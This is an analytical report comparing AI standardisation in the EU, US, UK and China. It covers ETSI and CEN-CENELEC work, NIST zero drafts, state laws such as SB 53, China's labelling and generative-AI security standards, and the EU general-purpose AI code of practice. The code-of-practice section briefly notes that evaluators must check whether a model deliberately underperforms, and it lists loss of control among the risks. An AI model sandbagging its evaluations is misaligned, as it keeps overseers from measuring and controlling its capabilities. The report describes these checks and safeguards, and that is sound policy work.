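ETSI presents EN 304 223 as ready to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, but the standard does not create a presumption of conformity with them. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standard intended to create that presumption, and JTC 21 is writing it as prEN 18282. A company can use ETSI's standard to prepare, but if the two standards differ, it will need to follow JTC 21's to get the presumption of conformity.

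In DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the British government promised to update the code to match the ETSI standard. In January 2026 the trade association techUK told its members in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the update would happen soon. In May the government's page for the code still showed only the original publication date. One British customer may therefore ask a supplier for the code while another asks for the standard, though the two have the same origin.

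The standard's definition of an AI system matches the one in SC 42's terminology standard word for word, so it differs from the AI Act's. The standard's references include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, Google's security framework and an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. So American organisations can affect a European standard through documents that the drafters find useful, even though ANSI has no vote on it.

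### The private American system

In the US, private organisations write most standards, and the government is one participant among many. ANSI, a non-profit organisation founded in 1918, accredits more than 200 organisations that write standards but writes none itself. It checks that their procedures are open and balanced, and represents the country in ISO and, through a national committee, in IEC. Two accredited organisations can publish competing standards on the same subject. ANSI is not required to adopt ISO or IEC standards, or to have conflicting American standards withdrawn.

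ANSI and BSI therefore have different things at stake when they vote. If SC 42 approves a robustness test that American companies dislike, they can ignore it at home, but they still care about the vote because foreign regulators and customers may require the test. BSI generally has to publish a test that CEN approves, even if British companies dislike it.

The American mirror committee for SC 42 belongs to INCITS, an organisation for information technology standards. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, runs INCITS. ITI also lobbies governments on AI rules, but it does not decide the American vote on its own. Companies, universities and federal agencies can join the committee for a fee and help settle the national position. The fees and time required favour large companies, as in Europe.

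Congress built federal policy on this private system through the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. In Circular A-119, the White House budget office explains this duty and judges standards bodies by their procedures, including openness, balance and a right of appeal. An agency can therefore use a standard from IEEE or ASTM as readily as one from ISO.

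### NIST, CAISI and the attempt to draft faster

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce, cannot fine an AI developer or keep a model off the market. Its most influential AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework is not a standard under the EU's definition, and no committee of countries voted on it, but companies in many countries use it. NIST has published tables that match the framework's contents to ISO/IEC 42001 and other texts.

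The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates advanced models, mainly for national security risks. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, assess foreign AI systems, oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and seek American dominance of international AI standards. Like the British institute, CAISI tests models and has no regulatory powers, but the British institute has no comparable role in trade policy. That role may make foreign delegates warier of CAISI's test methods, even when the methods are sound.

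NIST's answer to slow drafting is a pilot project that it calls "zero drafts", which it announced in 2025:

1. NIST chooses a subject and publishes an outline.
2. Anyone can comment, without joining a standards committee or paying a fee.
3. NIST writes a full draft and revises it after further comment.
4. NIST offers the draft to a private standards body, which can change it under its own rules.

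The first subjects for zero drafts were dataset and model documentation, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. If ANSI proposed a project in SC 42 based on a zero draft, the other countries would start by responding to an American document, though the draft would have been open to people who cannot afford to attend meetings.

A zero draft can shorten the preparatory stage, in which experts write the text, and may reduce later disagreement. But the ballots and comment periods in ISO and IEC still add up to about nine months, even if the first draft is perfect. Countries that object to the substance can also delay or defeat a zero draft like any other draft.

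In February 2026 CAISI began a similar effort on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It again relies on industry to write the standards, while NIST supplies research and brings the participants together.

### Federal policy on international standards and China

The Biden administration published the *National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* in May 2023. The strategy kept the private sector in the lead and proposed more research funding, wider participation, better training in standards work, and cooperation with allies to keep the international system fair.

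The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) keeps that lead but changes the aims. It says that several international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It tells the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework.

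The example of facial recognition applies better to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) than to SC 42. The ITU's members are governments, and Chinese companies submitted proposals on facial recognition there in the late 2010s. In SC 42, a Chinese proposal needs experts and votes from other countries, so the most useful American response is to send enough competent people to read drafts and propose better ones. The plan's general instruction to counter Chinese influence will achieve little unless companies and agencies pay for that work.

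American policy also makes Burnham's plan harder to carry out. In September 2026 Burnham proposed to the UN General Assembly "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that hours earlier President Trump had told the same meeting he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". The US could still support international standards on terminology or test methods, because these do not commit it to limits on AI.

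### What state laws do with standards

Several US states refer to standards in their AI laws. The laws differ in how precisely they identify the standards and in what a company gains by following them.

| Law | Documents it refers to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | National standards, international standards and industry best practice, none by name | The developer must publish how it approaches incorporating them |
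| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | Can support a defence if the company finds its own violation |
| Colorado, AI Act as passed in 2024 | NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Helps to show a reasonable risk programme and can support a defence |

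SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that includes how they approach incorporating national and international standards. The law does not require them to choose ISO/IEC 42001 or any other standard, and choosing one brings no presumption of conformity.

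But the developer must comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer writes that it will follow ISO/IEC 42001, California can then enforce that voluntary commitment. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to describe standards in general terms. SB 53 also requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, taking account of thresholds in international standards and federal law, so a vote in SC 42 could eventually affect which developers California regulates.

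New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. The Texas law is the closest of the four to the European model because a company can gain a legal advantage by following a specific document. That advantage is narrower than a presumption of conformity. The company must have found the violation through its own internal review, and the document is guidance from a federal agency. Colorado's act gave ISO/IEC 42001 a role by name, but the legislature postponed the act in 2025 before those provisions had applied to anyone.

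Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and asked for a draft federal law to displace them. The order did not repeal SB 53, which took effect three weeks later, because an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. If Congress displaced these laws without a substitute, American developers would lose a legal reason to explain their use of international standards, though foreign laws and customers might still give them reason to do so.

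### The transatlantic argument

The Office of the United States Trade Representative has complained for years, in its annual report on foreign trade barriers, that the EU favours European standards over international ones. An American manufacturer that meets an international standard may have to do more work for the European market, while a competitor that uses the European standard gets a presumption of conformity. American officials also dislike that the EU encourages other countries to adopt the European system. ITI and other industry groups have also argued that the Commission should build its AI rules on ISO and IEC work.

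ISO/IEC 42001 is the critics' best example. The US could vote on it and companies have paid for certificates, but the Commission then judged it unsuitable for the AI Act. Those companies now need a second standard for high-risk systems, one on which ANSI had no vote. The objection also has some basis in WTO law, at least for physical products.

The Commission mainly replies that risk means something different in ISO/IEC 42001 than in the AI Act, which would also let the EU invoke the WTO exception for inappropriate standards. It can add that using a harmonised standard is voluntary, that American companies take part through their European subsidiaries, and that many CEN and CENELEC standards are identical to international ones. The US adopts far fewer ISO and IEC standards than Europe does, which weakens its claim to speak for the international system.

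The reply is convincing on quality and risk management but much less so on measurement, and American companies can reasonably object if they have to repeat computer vision tests for the European market. The point about subsidiaries also applies more to IBM and Microsoft than to a small American developer with no office in the EU.

In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and the US said they intended to improve cooperation between their standards organisations in sectors of mutual interest. The statement did not give ANSI a vote in CEN or change the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that its digital rules were not up for negotiation. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, which gives American companies more time to prepare, but they will still need to follow European standards if they want the presumption of conformity.

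## China: national standards, binding rules and aims abroad

SAC, like ANSI, votes in SC 42 but not in CEN or CENELEC. Unlike ANSI, it is part of the government's market regulator, and it decides which national standards to start and publish. Government departments can make a standard mandatory, or make compliance with a recommended one a practical condition for launching an AI service. The requirements that matter most to chatbot providers in China came about in these two ways, without a vote in SC 42.

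### Who writes a Chinese standard

China has national, sectoral, local, association and enterprise standards. SESEC (2026), a European standardization project in China, counts more than 50,000 national standards, over 4,500 of them mandatory. Mandatory national standards have the code "GB", short for the Chinese words for "national standard", and recommended ones have "GB/T". "GB/Z" is used for guidance on technology that is still developing.

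The rules for making national standards have applied since March 2023 and appear in English as SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022):

| | Mandatory (GB) | Recommended (GB/T) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Health, safety, national security, the environment, basic economic and social needs | Anything that needs uniform technical requirements nationwide |
| Who leads the drafting | A central government department, which can delegate it to a technical committee | A technical committee |
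| Public comment on the draft | Normally at least 60 days, with notice to the WTO | Normally at least 60 days |
| Time allowed from plan to final draft | Normally 24 months | Normally 18 months |
| Who approves | The State Council (China's cabinet) or a body it authorises | SAC |

Companies, public bodies and individual citizens can all propose a standard. Drafters must compare their text with similar foreign and international standards, and give reasons if they do not adopt an international one. The government promotes adoption "in light of national conditions". SAC has about as much discretion under that wording as the European Commission has under "Union values and principles".

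Two committees do most of China's work on AI standards. One is a subcommittee of TC28, the information technology committee, and mirrors SC 42. The other is TC260, the cybersecurity committee, which also deals with what chatbots may say. The government's China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariat of both, so it prepares China's positions for SC 42 and also helps write the domestic security rules. Where those rules differ from the international standards, it is therefore unlikely to be because the drafters didn't know the standards.

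### Whether foreign companies can join and vote

Foreign-owned companies can join committees through their Chinese subsidiaries, and full members vote. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists 114 people for TC28's new term. The chairman is a vice minister of industry, and 13 members come from military or armed police bodies. Microsoft and AMD have one seat each, and Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other Chinese companies also have seats.

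China's rules for technical committees set much the same thresholds as ISO's. Two-thirds of those voting must be in favour and no more than a quarter against. If all 114 members vote, it takes 29 votes against to stop a draft, so Microsoft and AMD would need 27 other members to vote with them.

TC260's working groups are easier to enter than the full committee. In March 2026 TC260 publicly invited organisations to join a new group on AI security. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that the group soon had 89 members, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. TC260 lets only working-group members take part in drafting, but membership does not in itself give them a vote in the full committee.

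Foreign-invested companies held 5.4 per cent of the seats across all national committees in June 2025, down from 6.0 per cent at the end of 2023, according to SESEC's *Participation Statistics of Foreign Invested Enterprises in China's National Standardization Committees*. They may also have less influence than their seats suggest. In 2021 the president of the European Chamber of Commerce in China complained that committees sometimes kept foreign members out of discussions, as reported in *European business says technical standards new battleground for China, rest of world*. That complaint is five years old and was mainly about telecommunications, and it is too early to tell whether foreign members of the new AI security group can change a draft.

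### A mandatory standard: labelling AI-generated content

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, proposed the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 to accompany its rules on labelling AI-generated content. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a translation with commentary, describes mandatory standards as having almost as much authority as laws, and as often more useful to compliance staff because they are so specific.

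The standard describes labels that people can see or hear, and labels in a file's metadata. A label on an image must include "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word such as "generated", in characters at least 5 per cent as high as the image's shortest side. A label on a video must appear in the opening frames for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code. The metadata must record whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, and identify the service that produced it. Invisible watermarks are optional.

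If the recruitment-software company from the earlier examples offered Chinese applicants a chatbot, it would have to label the replies. App stores must also check compliance, as SESEC notes, so an unlabelled app may not reach its users.

GB 45438 incorporates only one document by reference, the Chinese standard for encoding characters, and adopts no ISO or IEC text. Like GB 45438, the AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content, but it does not prescribe the size of a caption or the name of a metadata field. A company can put both kinds of mark in one file, so the difference requires some engineering work but not two separate products.

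### A recommended standard that decides who can launch

GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the full text of the standard in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or ethnicity. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

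A provider must sample each source of training data, and may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". An appendix describes how to check the filtered data and the finished model:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data for each medium | 98% acceptable |
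| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | Bank of 2,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500 questions | 95% refused, in the 2024 document |
| Answers to questions the model should not refuse | Bank of 500 questions | No more than 5% refused, in the 2024 document |

The last test requires the model to answer questions, which must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other topics. This stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

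This standard sets a pass mark of 90 per cent in its main text, whereas European drafters have been reluctant to put pass marks into general AI standards. The appendix on methods is for reference only, and providers can assemble their own question banks, so 90 per cent may be much harder for one company to reach than for another. A 10 per cent failure rate does not mean that users see a harmful answer one time in ten, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the standard counts the model's raw output, before any filter.

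The standard is formally a recommendation. Its force comes from the 2023 *Interim Measures* on generative AI, issued by the CAC and other departments, which require providers of public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the CAC. The standard's introduction names these services as its main target and filing as one of the tasks it supports. Officials can check a filing against the standard clause by clause. A provider could argue for another method, but it would have to persuade the office that decides whether its service can launch. Chinese law gives neither side anything like the EU's presumption of conformity.

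The practice predates the standard: by the end of March 2025, when providers had only the 2024 document to work from, the CAC had already accepted filings for 346 services. SESEC describes an established pattern in China in which voluntary standards become de facto conditions of market access. CSET's editors are more doubtful about this standard, because fierce competition and frequent new models may make its stricter provisions hard to enforce.

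GB/T 45654 takes its terms from Chinese standards and is not based on any ISO or IEC text. Its 41 drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no subsidiary of a Western company.

### The Chinese edition of ISO/IEC 42001

China published ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, as GB/T 45081-2024 on 28 November 2024, 11 months after the original. The foreword to *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024) lists a shorter title as the only change. The ISO and IEC guide on adoption allows this kind of editorial change, so the Chinese edition still counts as identical.

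The US also has an identical edition, ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024)* (2024). CEN and CENELEC did not open their enquiry on adopting the text until a year after China had published it, so China and the US shared an AI management standard before Europe adopted it. But a certificate under GB/T 45081 does not replace a filing with the CAC or give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

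China has not treated every international text on AI this way. GB/T 46347-2025, on assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks, takes its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894 and adds risk levels and a method for scoring them. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) calls the standard "neither an adoption nor a modification". A planned standard on the risks of generative AI will probably be neither as well.

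| Chinese text | Status | Closest ISO/IEC text | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45081, AI management | Recommended | 42001 | Identical |
| GB/T 46347, risk management capability | Recommended | 23894 | Borrows the process; not an adoption |
| Generative AI risks (proposed) | Recommended | TS 25568 (in development) | Borrows the framework; not expected to be an adoption |
| GB/T 45654, generative AI security | Recommended, used in filing | None | National |
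| GB 45438, labelling | Mandatory | None | National |

In these five cases, the more directly a text controls what a service may do, the less of it comes from ISO and IEC. Europe made much the same distinction between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286.

### What China wants abroad

In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published the *National Standardization Development Outline*. It set a target of converting more than 85 per cent of international standards into national ones by 2025. The target covers all subjects, not AI in particular. China's rules on adopting international standards, translated by SESEC (2025), allow modified texts as well as identical ones. If the target uses the same definition, China could meet it while changing many of the international standards' technical requirements.

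The policy's other main aim is more influence over what ISO and IEC publish. SESEC's *Recent China's Standardization Development* (2026) describes this as moving from a "standards adopter" to a leader. The industry ministry's 2024 AI guidelines called for at least 50 new national and sectoral standards by 2026, and participation in at least 20 international ones.

China has done far more standards work at home than abroad. By December 2025 its planned system of AI standards had grown to 344 items, 64 more than in July, though many exist only as projects. Over 100 Chinese experts had registered in SC 42, where they had led six published documents and were leading five more. Two of the six are full international standards, on data quality and knowledge engineering, and the rest are technical specifications or reports. China may still have met the target of participating in 20 projects, because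 experts can participate in projects they don't lead. SESEC also credits China with leading SC 42's working group on data, but SC 42's business plan of September 2025 lists an American in that post.

China has also made broader diplomatic proposals. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 is one of four policy documents that guide the Chinese AI subcommittee. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible seat. In August 2026, the standards committee of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes the US, discussed harmonising AI standards at China's suggestion, according to China Daily's *APEC eyes need for standards to cover AI* (2026). These forums can build support for a proposal, but they do not vote on ISO and IEC texts.

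### Exporting requirements or importing them?

Some Western officials fear that China uses ISO and IEC to export its own requirements. Another interpretation is that China mostly adopts international management standards and keeps its rules on content and security national.

The titles of the 11 Chinese-led projects in SC 42 show little sign of the Chinese requirements we would expect if the first reading were right. Most are about data, computing and measurement, and none concerns labelling or political content. ISO/IEC TS 25568, the guidance on generative AI risks, is the obvious place to look for exported Chinese rules, since China leads the project and Alibaba Cloud staff contribute to it. The same people have proposed the Chinese standard on the subject, using the international draft's framework as their starting point. They told the Chinese committee that the draft's technical content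 was unlikely to suit China and would need substantial changes. They would have little need to rewrite the ISO text for use at home if their aim had been to write Chinese rules into it.

The view that China exports its standards is better supported for measurement methods. Chinese experts led the development of ISO/IEC TS 4213, the accuracy specification that JTC 21 planned to reference, so European laboratories may use a method developed under Chinese leadership. However, the specification sets no pass mark, and other countries had to approve it before publication.

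The import reading fits GB/T 45081, GB/T 45654 and the labelling standard well, but it leaves out much of what China keeps national. The AI subcommittee is also writing China's own tests for large models, and standards for AI chips and humanoid robots. One of its officials described the goal as a "closed-loop" system in which chips, models and test methods are all domestic. In February 2025 China issued a series on large models, beginning with *GB/T 45288.1-2025* (2025), which CESI calls the country's first national framework for evaluating them. Siemens was the only foreign company to help draft the first two parts. This work makes an American developer less likely to share test methods with China, which it might have expected to do even where the political rules differ.

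The evidence thus favours the view that China imports international AI standards rather than exporting its own, though nearly all it has imported are management system standards. That could change, because the subcommittee is drafting nine guidance documents on AI agents, most of them on how agents identify and communicate with one another, a subject with few international standards so far. TC260 has also set up a group whose tasks include preparing Chinese proposals for international cybersecurity standards. If China submitted its agent protocols to SC 42 largely unchanged and other countries approved them, the evidence that China exports its standards would be much stronger.

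### Frontier risks

Published comparisons of Chinese and Western rules for the most advanced models mostly cover voluntary commitments. In January 2025, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 with those that developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu signed both. Singer found that the two sets were converging. Both include red teaming, for example, but the Seoul commitments also ask each developer to define in advance which risks would be intolerable.

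The binding requirements differ more. GB/T 45654 mostly covers what a model tells its users. It does not list help with biological weapons or loss of human control separately among its 31 risks, and a provider could build the whole question bank without including a question on either. California's SB 53 covers such catastrophic risks but has no test for political content, so a model could satisfy either set of rules and fail the other.

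Chinese regulators are aware of these dangers. The second version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is a policy document that sets no pass marks, and no filing requirement depends on it.

China may get binding rules on control sooner through its work on AI agents. The CAC has proposed a mandatory standard that would require human intervention in agents' high-risk operations, continuous monitoring and an emergency shutdown. China Mobile is leading the drafting. Some participants object that nobody has settled what counts as an agent, and that the technology is too young for binding rules. TC260 is also preparing a mandatory standard for chatbots that imitate human companions, and expects approval in April 2027. China's procedure requires the government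 to notify the WTO of both drafts, so foreign developers without a seat in TC260 will at least be able to comment.

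## Requirements set without a vote of national bodies

Chinese regulators can write binding rules for AI agents without a vote in SC 42, and the EU set rules for general-purpose models without one in CEN or CENELEC. The most capable of these models raise some of the most serious safety questions, such as whether one could help a user make a biological weapon. Officials, invited experts, government laboratories and developers have provided most of the answers so far.

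| Route | Who writes the text | Who decides | Legal effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after public comment | The Commission and EU governments judge whether it is adequate | Signatories can rely on it to show compliance |
| Common specification | The Commission | The Commission, after a vote of EU governments | Presumption of conformity |
| Joint tests by government institutes | The institutes' staff | Each institute for itself | None directly |
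| Company-led guidance | Developers' staff | The companies | None directly |

### How the code of practice came about

The AI Act makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for getting a code of practice written. The office invited participants in July 2024 and held the opening meeting on 30 September. Nearly 1,000 took part, including developers, companies that build on their models, academics and campaign groups. Thirteen independent experts selected by the office led four working groups. One expert was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on deep learning.

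These experts published three drafts, took comments on each and released the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. Nobody voted on the text, so the experts decided which comments to accept. Hallensleben contrasts this with his own committee, JTC 21, where national standards bodies make the decisions. He writes that the AI Office directed the process for the code and has the decision-making power.

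EU governments had a say at the end, through a board with one representative from each. On 1 August 2025 the board and the Commission confirmed that the code was adequate. The Commission could have imposed common rules if the AI Office had judged the code inadequate, which gave developers a reason to compromise.

### What the code requires of model evaluations

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms these providers must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

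Signatories must evaluate their models for each such risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. They can choose methods such as benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. Evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least the skill and tools a likely misuser would have. They must also consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming. The results should be reproducible and hold outside the test environment.

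Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified. The provider describes its general approach in a safety framework and the results for each model in a report, and sends both to the AI Office.

The code requires all signatories to test their models, but it sets no common method and leaves the pass mark largely to the companies. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, based mainly on the model's capabilities, and decides in advance which levels it will accept. One developer could test knowledge of virology with 500 written questions, while another watches volunteers work in a laboratory. Both might comply, but their results would be hard to compare.

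The Commission also publishes guidance on what the code means, including *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers the commitment on who at a provider is responsible for systemic risk. Under the code, a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The report interprets these by the usual methods of EU law, draws on other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. A standards committee would settle such a question of meaning by amending its text and voting on the change.

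### Signatories and enforcement

When the Commission published the list in August 2025, 26 organisations had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act if it offers a model in the EU, and must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing makes this easier but does not give a presumption of conformity.

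The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It enforces the Act rather than the code, which remains voluntary. EUbusiness reports that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A recruitment-software company could use the second if the developer of its underlying model withheld information the Act entitles the company to. That month, the Commission also announced more than 180 signatories to a separate code on marking AI-generated content.

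The Act lets providers rely on the safety code until a harmonised standard is published, but the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026. National standards bodies will get a vote on these requirements only if the Commission makes that request.

### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if its request for a standard is refused, or if the standard is not delivered on time, does not sufficiently address fundamental rights, or does not comply with the request. In each case, it can do so only while no harmonised standard on the subject has been cited or is expected soon.

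The Commission must consult an advisory forum, in which CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have permanent seats. EU governments then vote in a committee under the same thresholds as in the Council. Germany, France and the Netherlands can together block a standard in CEN, but they would need a fourth country to block a common specification. The UK and Türkiye have no vote. If a harmonised standard on the same requirements is cited later, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specification.

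*Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), sets out the arguments for and against such specifications. Without a standard, companies often have to pay for an outside assessment, and a common specification could spare them that expense. But it is unclear who would draft one, or whether the process would be as open as a standards committee's. The board wants common specifications used only in well-defined exceptional cases. The German body KAN is also critical, and its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* refers to a position paper it wrote on the subject in 2024.

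Some of this criticism concerns Omnibus IV, a package of amendments to older product laws. According to Kommerskollegium, ten sectoral laws already provided for common specifications, and the Commission wanted to add them to 16 more without an explicit duty to consider harmonised standards first. The European Parliament wanted the right to send the Commission a detailed objection to any such specification, and wanted the Commission's new power to end once a revised law on standardisation took effect. The criticism applies less to the AI Act, because Article 41 requires the Commission to ask for a standard first.

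Copyright is a more awkward problem. After the Court's 2024 ruling on public access, harmonised standards based on ISO and IEC texts stopped reaching the Commission for citation, and the two organisations sued the Commission. Kommerskollegium warns that a common specification that reproduced an ISO text could face the same dispute, while one that avoided ISO texts would weaken alignment with the rest of the world. The dispute also gives JTC 21 a practical reason to write its own standards, because a text it develops jointly with SC 42 could pass both votes and still not be offered for citation.

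The case for a common specification under the AI Act is strongest for accuracy and robustness, because JTC 21's list of major work in July 2026 had no separate project on them. The case is weak for risk management, because a draft has already gone to enquiry. The Commission would also need people who can write a common specification, and many of them are busy in JTC 21.

### The proposed Standardisation Regulation

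On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the EU's general law on standardisation. The Dutch government's note on the proposal, available as 1848.nl's *Herziening normalisatieverordening* (2026), gives its number as COM(2026) 780 and assigns it to the ministers responsible for competitiveness. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes these main changes:

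- **External specifications:** the Commission could make more use of technical specifications written elsewhere, under defined conditions and safeguards.
- **Interim deliverables:** companies could use an interim document to support a claim of conformity while the full standard is still in development.
- **Other organisations:** bodies besides CEN, CENELEC and ETSI could contribute to urgent or highly specialised technical work.
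- **Common specifications:** these would remain a fallback, under clearer rules.
- **Coordination abroad:** the EU would coordinate its positions in international standards work more closely.

The Commission expects the measures to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The six years presumably include preparing the request and checking the result, since CEN and CENELEC report far shorter times for drafting their own texts.

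EUbusiness mentions no change to the membership of CEN and CENELEC or to how they count votes. National bodies could still lose influence through the provision on other organisations. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from the Greek open-source association ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, reads this provision as letting the Commission send standardisation requests to those organisations directly, and considers this perhaps the most important change. At present the Commission may send requests only to organisations in which national bodies take the final decisions.

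If the Commission asked IEEE for a method of testing AI agents, American engineers could vote on a text for EU law while BSI and DIN could not, because IEEE's voters are individuals or companies. Parliament and Council could prevent this by extending the present rule to the new organisations. The Dutch news site Nieuws.nl's *EU-normen buiten Europa* (2026) reports that the Commission wants standards from outside the EU to be an exception, and names AI among the sectors concerned. That is in some tension with what Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president, has said, which is that Europe should not "simply follow standards designed elsewhere".

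Coordination abroad could matter more for SC 42, where EU countries probably have enough votes to block a draft but have shown little sign of voting as a bloc. The Commission says the coordination will respect WTO principles, but if EU countries started voting together, American critics of Europe's many votes would have a stronger case.

Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC support faster standards but argue that parts of the Commission's proposal could weaken and fragment the system. Their objection is predictable because they would lose some of their privileged position, but there is a real risk that rival bodies will write overlapping texts. Adach (2026), writing for OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal. OpenForum Europe promotes open technology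 and expects open-source organisations to benefit. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ also supports the proposal, but notes that the procedure for common specifications differs from the one in Omnibus IV and wants the Commission to choose a single approach.

SMEunited, which represents small firms, warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which SMEunited and a builders' confederation joined in December, asks for stronger representation. The consumer organisation ANEC had argued beforehand that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It also wanted a permanent team in the Commission, rather than outside consultants, to assess standards.

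ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reports that the proposal would require standards organisations to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard. This would address some of the criticism of JTC 21's secrecy and provide some of the openness that Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Ombudsman have asked for. Parliament and Council still have to agree on the text, so the requirement may come too late for the standards that companies need by December 2027.

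### The network of government evaluators

Several governments test advanced models themselves. In November 2024 their institutes formally launched a network in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The members do not vote on standards, and none has to accept another's test results.

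By the end of 2025 they had carried out three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test:

| Exercise | What they tested | How |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages |
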